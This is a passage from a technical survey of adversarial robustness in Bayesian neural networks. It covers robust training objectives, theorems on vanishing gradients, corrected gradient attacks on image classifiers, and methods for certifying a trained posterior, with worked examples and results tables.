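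The likelihood is proper as long as the channel depends only on x and w. Every label's probability is then an average over the same corrupted inputs, so the probabilities sum to 1. On the example network, a channel that leaves the input unchanged a quarter of the time and otherwise moves it to (0.4, 0.1) gives class 1 a probability of 0.702 and class 2 a probability of 0.298. The class 1 value matches the robust likelihood, but unlike the robust likelihood's values, these two sum to 1.

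Most attacks, however, use the true label, because they try to raise the loss on it. Arce and colleagues recover ordinary adversarial training from their model by making the channel always return the worst input, replacing the posterior with its most probable point, and using a flat prior. The worst input in that derivation depends on y, although the channel in their model does not. With such a channel, the worst input is again chosen separately for each label, and the sum on the example network falls back to 0.84. An attack on the network's predicted label would avoid this, because it needs only x and w.

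To make the objective easy to estimate from random draws, Arce and colleagues replace the logarithm of the average over attacks with the average of the logarithms, which is never higher. This change also removes the cap that the robust likelihood puts on the loss when λ is above zero, so a single input can contribute an arbitrarily large loss.

Both objectives still average over attacks, which helps when the attacker's method is uncertain but is a drawback for certification. Wicker and colleagues make this objection to Ye and Zhu's method, and it applies equally to the channel. If the channel assigns 1% of its probability to some region of the ε-ball, a network can misclassify every input there and still give the true label a likelihood of 0.99 or slightly more.

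## Whether a posterior is robust without robust training: theorems and attacks

Robust likelihoods, Adv-BNN and attack channels all change what the network learns from. Several papers argue that these changes may be unnecessary because an ordinary posterior already gives a BNN some protection. One argument is that the sampled networks disagree on inputs unlike the training data, so their average cannot be confidently wrong there. Another is that the gradients of the sampled networks cancel out, so an attacker has no direction to follow.

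### Disagreement away from the data

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an idealised BNN has no adversarial examples, but they define the term narrowly. They call a prediction confident if its probability is above 1 − τ, and suggest τ = 0.1. An adversarial example is either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a perturbation that turns a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of another. With τ = 0.1, a perturbation that moves the network from the right class at 0.95 to the wrong class at 0.8 does not count, although it changes the decision.

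The proof assumes that the sampled networks fit the training data perfectly, including every transformed copy that ought to keep its label, such as a shifted digit. It also assumes that the networks disagree strongly everywhere outside small balls around those points. The measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the weights and the label:

MI = H(average prediction) − average of H(individual prediction)

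where H is entropy. If two networks both give a class probability 0.5, MI is zero. If one network is certain of the class and the other is certain of its opposite, the average is still 0.5, but MI is ln 2, or 0.69.

The output varies continuously with the input, so each training point has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside these balls, MI exceeds the entropy of a prediction with probability 0.9 (about 0.33). The entropy of the average prediction is never lower than MI, so the average probability there lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Every input therefore gets either a correct confident prediction or an unconfident one.

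A model could pass this test by classifying only its training points and abstaining on everything else, which is why the transformed copies matter. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two concentric spheres, one for each class. A BNN with no built-in symmetry would be uncertain almost everywhere on the spheres, but a rotation-invariant BNN needs only one training point per sphere to classify every point on both.

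As printed, though, no continuous two-class model can meet the condition on disagreement. Confident predictions lie arbitrarily close to a point on the edge of the balls, so by continuity the entropy there is at most 0.33. But the point is outside the balls, so its MI must be above 0.33, and MI cannot exceed entropy. One can repair the theorem by requiring only that the average probability stay between 0.1 and 0.9 outside the balls, which is all the proof uses, but the assumption is then very close to the conclusion. Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove that an idealised BNN exists. The theorem also does not give the size of the balls. If they are much smaller than the attacker's ε, a tiny perturbation is enough to make the system decline to answer.

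Their experiments tested whether a real BNN comes close to the ideal. They built a set of digit images with calculable probability density by decoding 5,000 samples from a generative network's two-dimensional code space, and trained a small convolutional BNN on it with HMC. Disagreement rose as the density of the images fell. They also ran a momentum-based gradient attack that had won a 2017 competition. With perturbations of up to 0.1, the attack changed the BNN's label on 14% of images, and random noise of the same size changed it on 10%. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. With perturbations of up to 0.2, they were 32% and 23% for the BNN, and 97% and 3% for the ordinary network.

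The BNN did much better against the attack and worse against noise. But the attack computed each gradient from a single newly drawn network, and Zimmermann later showed that such gradients had made Adv-BNN look stronger than it was. Momentum averages out some of the randomness in these gradients by carrying over gradients from earlier steps, but the experiment does not show how much.

Inference that takes less compute fell short of the ideal even without such an attack. Monte Carlo dropout, a form of variational inference that switches off random units each time the network runs, left "holes", regions far from the data where the sampled networks agreed. Gal and Smith found these holes by searching the code space without using gradients. Of the nonsense images they generated this way, 76% got a prediction above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though the sample was only 15 images.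 An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of the holes. Gal and Smith concluded that the main difficulty was approximate inference, which does not raise uncertainty fast enough.

### Gradients that cancel

A second line of theory starts from the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Images of digits, for example, occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Suppose a network computes x₁ + c·x₂ and all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0. The data do not constrain c, because x₂ is always zero. An ordinary network ends training with some value of c, and if that value is large, an attacker can greatly change the output by slightly changing x₂. In a BNN where c and −c are equally probable, the average output is x₁, so changing x₂ does not affect it.

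Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, generalised this picture. They take the limit of unlimited data and a network large enough to reach zero loss on the whole manifold. The loss then has no slope along the manifold, so any slope must be at right angles to it. For any network with such a slope at some point, they construct another that agrees with it on the manifold and has the opposite slope at that point. The two networks have the same posterior density under a flat prior, so they conclude that the gradient averaged over the posterior is zero.

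The conclusion does not quite follow. Each network may have a mirror image, but if nine in ten weight settings produce a slope of +1 and the tenth produces −1, the average slope is 0.8. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, describes the earlier claim about the average as a conjecture and proves it in a narrower setting. The journal version was published in April 2025.

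The narrower setting is an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights. Such a network is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The proof also requires the manifold to be a linear subspace, like a flat sheet through the origin. If v is a direction normal to the sheet and the kernel has the form g(x·x′), its slope in that direction is

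g′(x·x′) · (v·x′) = 0

because every training input x′ lies in the sheet and is at right angles to v. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of these kernel values, so its normal slope is zero too. The result holds for a training set of any size, for regression and classification, and for the kernels of common wide networks.

The same calculation shows why the cancellation occurs. Under the prior, the slope perpendicular to the sheet at any point on it is uncorrelated with every output on the sheet, and in a Gaussian process this makes them independent. The training data therefore carry no information about the slope, which keeps its prior distribution, symmetric about zero. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the variance of the slope does not vanish, so an individual network drawn from the posterior can still have a large slope, however much data there are.

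For the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), a stronger result than the theorem holds. Moving a point of the sheet a distance d at right angles to it multiplies every kernel value, and therefore the mean output, by exp(−d²/2ℓ²). If the labels are +1 and −1 and the sign of the mean decides the class, no such move changes the decision, whatever its length. In this idealised case, averaging makes the classifier robust to perturbations at right angles to the sheet.

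### What the limit leaves out

Nobody can check these assumptions on a real image classifier. The true manifold is unknown and unlikely to be flat, the network has finite width, and its posterior is approximate. Bortolussi and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that curvature may matter little, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a curved manifold is nearly flat at short distances. Carbone and colleagues concede that they cannot rigorously tell how close a given network is to the limit. They also object that Gal and Smith's condition is hard to check in practice, because it requires knowing every symmetry of the data.

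In the exact limit, the gradient of the loss does not distinguish a BNN from an ordinary network. A smooth, non-negative loss has a minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero in every direction. This applies to each zero-loss network separately, Bayesian or not. The theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues concerns the gradient of the output, which can be large in a single network and still average to zero over the posterior.

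An ε-ball can be unsafe even when the gradient of the average output is zero at its center. Suppose two equally probable networks have margins of 2 + 30t − 100t² and 2 − 30t − 100t² at a distance t from the data in some normal direction. At t = 0, both give the true class a probability of 0.88, and their slopes cancel. At t = 0.2, the margins are 4 and −8, the average probability is 0.49, and the decision has changed. PGD would not move if it started at the data point, but from a random start nearby it would find a slope to follow.

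Finite networks also keep some slope at the data point. Bortolussi and colleagues measured it on a regression problem with two inputs and data on the line x₁ = x₂. With 512 hidden units, the average slope normal to this line was 0.013 for a BNN sampled with HMC and 0.123 for an ordinary network. With 16 units, the slopes were 0.056 and 0.434. The BNN's slope was about eight or nine times smaller, but the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient component. Carbone and colleagues point out that a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign could still guide an effective attack.

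### Experiments that appeared to confirm the theory

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs with HMC and with variational inference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. As they averaged the gradient over more posterior samples, its components shrank, and by 100 samples they had settled around zero. They then attacked 500 images at ε = 0.1, using the gradient averaged over 250 samples. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random.

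| Accuracy after perturbation | Random signs | One gradient step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than PGD. Carbone and colleagues correctly took this as evidence that the vanishing gradient had made the attacks ineffective, but it also means that the PGD figures can't be used as estimates of robustness. The randomly perturbed images lie in the same ε-balls, so the robust accuracy of the HMC network on those MNIST images is at most 85.0%, not the 97.0% measured under PGD.

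In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 BNNs, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to the one-step attack. Variational BNNs showed no such benefit, and more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. The comparison used a different ε for each training method, so it shows trends within a method better than differences between methods.

Bortolussi and colleagues ran new attacks on networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, PGD reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 86.4% for the HMC network, from 97.4% to 50.8% for the variational network, and from 98.4% to 33.4% for an ordinary network. The variational result is far below the 93.8% in the earlier paper, though the network was different. They also tried ZOO, which queries the network and estimates the gradient from small differences in the loss. ZOO was also less effective on BNNs, which they took as a hint that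 the protection extends beyond gradient attacks. This is weak evidence, because ZOO still relies on an estimated gradient and would also fail if the loss were numerically flat.

### How an attack on an averaged prediction can fail

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code behind several of these claims and attributed the apparent robustness to errors in the attacks. Most of the errors come from applying tools made for one network to an average of many networks.

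An attacker can follow the gradient of the average loss or the gradient of the loss of the average prediction. Carbone and colleagues used the average loss, but the deployed system classifies by the average prediction. Suppose two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the second to 0.05 raises the average loss by 0.35 but lowers the average probability by only 0.025. Lowering the first to 0.5 raises the average loss by only 0.29 but lowers the average probability by 0.2. An attack on the average loss therefore favors perturbations that mainly affect networks that already misclassify the input.

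Numerical precision causes another failure. The BNNs in that experiment had very large logits. When one logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the softmax probabilities of the other classes round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed gradient is exactly zero. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of the samples. These zeros come from rounding rather than averaging, although they look just like the cancellation that the theory predicts. Dividing the logits by 100 while computing the attack restores the gradient, and the perturbed images are then tested on the original network.

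All the implementations that Feng and colleagues examined also applied the softmax twice. A BNN outputs averaged probabilities, but standard attack software is written to take logits and applies its own softmax. With ten classes, if one has probability 1 and the rest have 0, the second softmax changes these values to 0.23 and 0.085. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, instead of from zero to infinity. Feng and colleagues say that this weakens the attack.

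The code for a regularisation method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 attacked one randomly chosen network at each step, with a step size thousands of times larger than the radius of the perturbation ball. After corrections, MNIST accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%.

When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack on the networks of Carbone and colleagues, accuracy on MNIST under PGD fell from 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC and from 93.8% to 0.1% for variational inference. However, the appendix by Feng and colleagues gives ε = 0.3 for the new attack, three times the original radius, so some of the drop comes from the larger ball. The revised results of Bortolussi and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because their attack formula still averages the gradients of the individual losses.

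Feng and colleagues report that the code for Wicker and colleagues' method also used the double softmax and the averaged gradients. By their account, this gave an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST an accuracy of 40% under attack at ε = 0.1, where a correct attack would leave about 6%. This casts doubt on the method's empirical robust accuracy but not on its certificates, since IBP does not depend on an attack.

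Some of these failures are easy to detect. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the gradients during the attack and enlarging the ball until the model fails. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty. They also suggest attacking a few fixed posterior samples, which removes the randomness. The random-sign control of Carbone and colleagues is another test, because an attack that does less damage than random noise has not found the worst case.

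### Labels and uncertainty under corrected attacks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference (FSVI), a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They ran PGD for 40 steps against the average prediction of ten posterior samples, and averaged 100 samples for the final prediction.

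| Data and network | Unperturbed | One gradient step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, ordinary network | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1, HMC | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1, ordinary network | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, FSVI | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, ordinary network | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

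Dropout and Bayes by Backprop did no better under PGD. These radii are large enough to break almost any network without robust training, so a modest advantage might not show. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test at smaller radii. They found no marked advantage for BNNs, though results varied a good deal with random seeds and training settings.

The case for BNNs depends at least as much on their uncertainty, since a system could withstand an attack by detecting it and declining to answer. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the highest-entropy images first. Their score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the model misclassifies every attacked image and classifies every clean one correctly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector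 that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

PGD+, a two-stage attack written for this purpose, takes 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the entropy, while staying within ε of the original image. A separate test used semantic shift, in which half the inputs come from a different dataset, here images of clothing shown to a digit classifier. The network should be uncertain about all the clothing images, and the attack perturbs them to make it certain.

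| Average score on MNIST | HMC | Dropout | Bayes by Backprop | FSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks, PGD | 63.2% | 24.6% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| Detecting attacks, PGD+ | 60.2% | 27.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| Semantic shift, no attack | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Semantic shift, attacked | 47.2% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Ordinary PGD, which targets only the label, already pushed the approximate methods well below random rejection. Their entropy was lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so a system that rejected high-entropy inputs would have discarded clean images and kept attacked ones. HMC did better. On MNIST it still detected attacks somewhat better than chance, which fits Gal and Smith's view that good inference matters, but on Fashion-MNIST its score under PGD+ was 41.3%.

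Feng and colleagues criticise a 2018 study in which Gal and Smith used dropout to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. The study's code clipped noisy images with pixel values from 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, which erased most of their content. It also let the network's normalisation layers adapt to each test batch, which contained only one kind of image. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance. Feng and colleagues did not repeat Gal and Smith's separate HMC experiment.

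Their HMC results also have limits. The network had only about 100,000 parameters. The appendix describes a chain that used 10,000 training images, discarded 100 draws and kept the next 100, which is short for a method whose guarantee holds in the limit of a long run. The appendix also gives an accuracy of around 96%, whereas the main results give 99.3%. The experiments show that BNNs trained with HMC in this way are vulnerable, but they do not establish how the exact posterior would behave.

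### Whether the theorems and the attacks conflict

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory of vanishing gradients, and their results are consistent with it. The theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues covers the average slope at points on a flat manifold, for an infinitely wide network with its exact posterior. The attacks changed the decisions of finite networks with approximate posteriors, at inputs up to ε away from real images. They do undermine the expectation that an accurate BNN of ordinary size would retain much of the protection the theorem describes.

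Certified robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. PGD at ε = 0.3 reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.6%, so even a perfect verifier could certify no more than 0.6% of the test images at that radius. Raising this limit requires a different posterior, and therefore a change in training.

At smaller radii the ceiling is higher, and a BNN without robust training may be safe on many inputs. IBP may still fail to prove it, and Wicker and colleagues obtained essentially no certified accuracy after standard training. Feng and colleagues caution that certified methods in general give guarantees only for perturbations much smaller than those in standard attack benchmarks.

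## Certificates computed for a trained posterior

After training produces a posterior, a verifier can try to prove that the BNN is safe around a given input. The proof has to cover every input in the ε-ball, as it would for an ordinary network, and also account for the spread of the weights. The five methods described below differ mainly in how they handle that spread. They also certify different properties, so their published percentages are hard to compare.

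### Two meanings of robust

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two properties and compute bounds for both. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe on the whole ε-ball:

P_safe = Prob[ f(x′, w) is safe for every x′ in the ε-ball ], with w drawn from the posterior

For a classifier, "safe" usually means that the true class has the highest logit. Decision robustness holds if the decision taken from the posterior predictive is safe for every input in the ball, and fails otherwise. Probabilistic robustness is instead a number between 0 and 1.

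Neither property implies the other, as shown by the two networks used earlier to compare Adv-BNN with the robust likelihood. With two classes, network A gives the true class probability 0.9 on one half of the ball and 0.3 on the other, and network B does the reverse. Each network misclassifies half the ball, so P_safe is 0, but their average probability for the true class is 0.6 everywhere in the ball, so the decision is robust.

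For the converse, suppose that 60% of the posterior consists of networks that give the true class a probability of at least 0.51 throughout the ball, so P_safe is at least 0.6. The other 40% may all give the true class a probability of 0 at the same input. The average there can then fall to 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.306, which changes the decision.

Probabilistic robustness guarantees the decision if P_safe is 1, because every network then ranks the true class first at every input, and so does their average. Wicker and colleagues mention work from 2021 that enforces this by restricting the posterior to weights known to be safe. If P_safe is below 1, a stricter definition of "safe" can still guarantee the decision. For example, if a safe network must give the true class a probability of at least 0.9, then P_safe = 0.6 guarantees an average of at least 0.54.

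In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) argue that decision robustness is the more practical target, because BNNs make predictions by averaging. They also consider a weaker probabilistic property, the share of networks that are safe at each input taken separately. In the example with networks A and B, that share is one half at every input, although neither network is safe on the whole ball. P_safe is the right quantity for a system that draws one network and keeps using it, because a bad draw would leave the system exposed to attack for as long as it ran.

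### Bounding each sampled network

In their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues certify the decision of a fixed set of N networks drawn from the approximate posterior. For each network, IBP gives a lower bound on the probability of the true class over the ball and an upper bound on the probability of each wrong class. The upper bound combines the highest logit of the wrong class with the lowest logits of all the others. The verifier then averages each bound over the N networks. Their Theorem 1 states that if the averaged lower bound for the true class is higher than the averaged upper bound for every wrong class, then no input in the ball changes the decision.

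The theorem holds because an average of lower bounds is a lower bound on the average. Like the robust likelihood, the certificate can be too strict, because it uses each network's own worst input. For networks A and B, the averaged bound is 0.3 for the true class and 0.7 for the wrong class, so the certificate fails even if the bound for each network is exact.

Splitting the ball solves this case. Within each half, one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, so the averaged bound is 0.6 and both halves pass. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving every pixel's range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so splitting is practical only along a few well-chosen directions.

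Another remedy is to keep track of the input until the end. Linear bound propagation (LBP) bounds each layer between linear functions of its input, whereas IBP uses constants. Suppose t describes the position in the ball and runs from −1 to 1, and LBP gives lower bounds of 0.6 + 0.3t and 0.6 − 0.3t on two networks' outputs for the true class. Minimising each bound separately and then averaging gives 0.3, whereas averaging the bounds first gives 0.6. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) note in *BNN-DP* that their method, described below, reduces to bounding the average in this way when the posterior is a finite set of networks.

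Theorem 1 requires only one bound calculation per network, and the spread of the weights does not loosen the result. Wicker and colleagues applied it to networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they used a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units, at ε = 1/255.

### Boxes of weights

A Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks, so a verifier cannot check them one at a time. Wicker and colleagues published a method in 2020 that checks whole boxes of weights, and the 2023 paper extends it. To get a lower bound on P_safe, the verifier proceeds as follows:

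1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. Pass the ε-ball and the box of weights through the network together, using IBP or LBP.
4. Keep the box if every possible output is safe.
5. After many draws, add up the posterior probability of the boxes it has kept, counting any overlaps only once.

IBP needs one change for this. A layer now multiplies an uncertain weight by an uncertain activation, and the lowest and highest products occur at corners of the two intervals, so the verifier computes all four corner products and keeps the extremes. LBP needs linear bounds on the same product. If w is at least w_L and z is at least z_L, then (w − w_L)(z − z_L) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

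wz ≥ w_L z + z_L w − w_L z_L

The right-hand side is linear in both w and z.

This example uses the small network from the background section, with the input (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. The table shows the effect of letting each of the network's eight weights also move up or down by a fixed amount.

| Change allowed in each weight | Hidden units | Logits | Lower bound on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.1, 0.5] and [0.9, 1.5] | [0.4, 1.4] and [−0.65, 0.05] | 0.35 |
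| 0.05 | [0.065, 0.535] and [0.875, 1.545] | [0.27, 1.56] and [−0.79, 0.17] | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | [0.03, 0.57] and [0.85, 1.59] | [0.14, 1.72] and [−0.93, 0.29] | −0.15 |

The verifier accepts the box with changes of up to 0.05 and rejects the larger one. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian and centered on these weights, with independent standard deviations of 0.02. The accepted box then extends 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. Each weight falls within that range with probability 0.9876, and all eight do with probability 0.9876⁸ = 0.905, which is a lower bound on P_safe. If the standard deviations were 0.05, the same box would contain only 4.7% of the posterior.

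Boxes can also give a lower bound on the posterior predictive. Each box contributes its probability times the lowest softmax value of the true class within it, and the region outside the boxes contributes zero. In the example, the lowest margin of 0.10 corresponds to a softmax value of 0.525, so the bound is 0.905 × 0.525 = 0.475. This is below one half, so the decision is not certified even though at least 90% of the posterior is safe.

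The verifier computes an upper bound on P_safe by finding boxes of unsafe weights and subtracting their probability from 1. An attack helps by supplying a perturbed image. If every network in a box misclassifies that image, the whole box is unsafe.

### Why boxes fail in large networks

The probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so it shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows. A layer that connects the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 512 hidden units has 401,408 weights. For independent Gaussian weights, a box centred on the mean holds the following share of the posterior:

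| Width on each side | 8 weights | 1,000 weights | 401,408 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 97.9% | 6.7% | less than 10⁻⁴⁷¹ |
| 4 standard deviations | 99.9% | 93.9% | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 standard deviations | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 79% |

Useful boxes for a large layer must therefore extend about five standard deviations on each side. But wider boxes give looser bounds, because the verifier has to allow for all the weights taking their most harmful values at once.

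According to the 2023 paper, the number of boxes needed for a given accuracy grows quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) say in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that it grows exponentially, and the table supports exponential growth. A centred box holds more probability than any other box of the same size, so covering the posterior of the large layer would take more than 10⁴⁷¹ boxes of three standard deviations.

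This raises a problem for some results in the 2023 paper. For an MNIST network with 128 hidden units, Wicker and colleagues report using five boxes with a width of 2.5 standard deviations. The network has about 100,000 weights, so by the paper's formula for Gaussian posteriors, the five boxes together contain less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁰ of the probability. The lower bound on the posterior predictive can't exceed that total, yet the paper reports an average lower bound above 0.5 at ε = 0.075. The same conflict affects the paper's largest network, a traffic-sign classifier with 471,000 parameters, for which they used three boxes of three standard deviations. Either the boxes were much wider than stated, or Wicker and colleagues did not calculate their probability with the formula. Until someone resolves this, the paper's certificates for Gaussian posteriors are not reliable evidence of how far the method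 scales.

The results for HMC are not affected. HMC produces a list of N networks, so each box shrinks to a single point that has probability 1/N, and together the points make up the whole approximate posterior. The bound on the posterior predictive is then the same as in Theorem 1.

Batten and colleagues found a related error in the code for the 2020 paper. For each weight, the code merged the intervals from all the boxes and computed the probability of the merged set, then multiplied these probabilities across weights. Suppose there are two weights and two safe boxes, one holding the lower half of both weights and the other the upper half of both. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so the correct total is 0.5. But the merged intervals cover the whole range of each weight, so the code would report 1 × 1 = 1, counting combinations of a low and a high weight that nobody had verified. Batten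 and colleagues say that the published method was correct but the values the code produced were large overestimates. Their finding concerns the 2020 code and does not by itself explain the 2023 figures.

### Searching for larger boxes

The original method uses the same box width for every image, even when the network classifies an image with a large margin and much wider boxes might pass. Batten and colleagues let the width depend on the image. Their pure iterative expansion (PIE) starts with a small box around a sampled weight setting and checks it with LBP. If the box is safe, PIE tries two times the original width, then three times, and so on until a check fails. It keeps the last box that passed.

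Gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE) also changes the shape of the box. It computes how the margin at the unperturbed input changes with each weight, and extends the box further in the directions that increase the margin or leave it unchanged. In the small example network, the margin is 1.5 times the second hidden unit minus twice the first. GIE would therefore extend the box further upwards for the weights into the second unit and further downwards for the weights into the first. If ReLU has switched a unit off, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the margin, so GIE extends the box in both directions for those weights.

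Batten and colleagues state that PIE and GIE both give bounds at least as high as the fixed boxes do when all three start from the same sampled weights. The proof works for PIE, which checks the fixed box before expanding it. They call the proof for GIE similar, but GIE's first box is already larger than the fixed one, so it can fail the check where the fixed box would pass. The claim therefore holds for GIE only if the extra extension is small enough.

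Each method received the same number of LBP calls per image, and a grid search set the width of the fixed boxes. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 units at ε = 0.025, the average lower bound on P_safe rose from 10.0% with fixed boxes to 35.0% with PIE and 37.3% with GIE. On one CIFAR-10 image, the gradient-based extension alone raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. The gain was small for networks on which nearly every image was either easy or nearly impossible to certify. In an MNIST network with 256 hidden units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

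This success is partly due to the networks themselves. Batten and colleagues took six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper and noticed that their posteriors had standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵, so five standard deviations change a weight by only about 0.00005. Even if all 784 pixels were fully white, such changes could move a hidden unit's input by at most 0.04. These BNNs are close to ordinary networks because there is very little uncertainty about their weights. Batten and colleagues therefore trained two more networks with standard deviations of about 10⁻³, for which the corresponding limit is 3.9. Both were fairly small, with two hidden layers of 50 or 150 units each. GIE proved an average P_safe of 71.8% for the smaller one at ε = 0.01 and 56.4% for the larger at ε = 0.001.

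The reported result on CIFAR-10 is 35.6%, for a network with five ordinary convolutional layers followed by three Bayesian layers. But ε was 0 in that test, so the bound covers only variation in the weights at the unperturbed image and gives no guarantee against an attacker.

### Averaging one layer at a time

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, certifies decision robustness without looking for boxes of safe weights. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step. Suppose that z is the vector of activations entering the last layer. If V_K(z) is the expected softmax output given z, averaged over the last layer's weights, then one can define a function for each earlier layer in turn:

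V_K(z) = E[ softmax(W_K z) ]

V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k(ReLU(W_{k−1} z)) ]

Each expectation is over the weights of a single layer. After the recursion reaches the first layer, V₀(x) is the posterior predictive at x. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, as they are in most variational approximations.

The gain comes from what happens inside a layer. For a given z, the input to a hidden unit is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, and therefore Gaussian itself. An integral over 784 weights becomes an integral over one number, and for ReLU it has a closed form. If the unit's input has mean μ and standard deviation s, its expected output is

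E[ReLU] = μ Φ(μ/s) + s φ(μ/s)

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With μ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the expected output is 0.306. A method that allows for every value within three standard deviations would have to treat the output as anything from 0 to 0.9.

The probability of a region also depends on the number of units, not the number of weights. A box that extends four standard deviations either side of the mean for each of 512 hidden units contains 97% of the probability, whereas a box of the same width in standard deviations for the 401,408 weights feeding into those units contains about 10⁻¹¹.

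The exact functions V_k are too complicated to optimise, so Adams and colleagues bound them from above and below. A forward pass finds a box for each layer that contains nearly all of the probability. The region outside each box gets a cruder bound, so the proof covers the whole posterior. A backward pass starts with the lowest and highest softmax values in each region of the output and carries piecewise linear bounds back to the input. The last step minimises and maximises these bounds over the ε-ball. Computation grows polynomially with the network's depth and width. Dividing the boxes into finer regions can take exponentially longer, but two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all their experiments.

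The certified radius, the largest ε at which the decision can be certified, shrinks quickly as layers are added. Averaged over 100 test images, it was 0.0131 for MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, 0.0049 with two layers of 256 and 0.0032 with three layers of 64.

Depth was an even bigger problem in regression. The experiments on Kin8nm, a dataset on the movement of a robot arm, measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average prediction. With 256 units per layer, this gap was 0.040 for one hidden layer, 0.97 for two and 69.5 for three, even though ε fell from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0005. The three-layer bounds were still far tighter than those of the competing method, whose gap was over 3 million.

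### Multipliers that are functions

A competing method, the functional Lagrangian of Berrada and colleagues, also certifies the averaged prediction. It starts from a standard technique in constrained optimisation. The constraints here require each layer's activations to follow from those of the layer before. A Lagrangian method replaces these constraints with a penalty for violating them, which splits one hard problem into a separate, easier problem for each layer. Any choice of penalty gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use gradient descent to search for the penalty that gives the tightest bound.

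For a BNN, each constraint relates two probability distributions. Berrada and colleagues therefore make the penalty a function of the activations, and they prove that the best function would make the bound exact:

λ_K(z) = the quantity to be bounded, and λ_k(z) = E[ λ_{k+1}(next layer's activations) given z ]

Apart from notation, this is the same recursion as in BNN-DP. The methods differ in how they approximate the ideal functions. Adams and colleagues use piecewise linear bounds, whereas Berrada and colleagues use a single linear function per layer in their experiments on BNNs.

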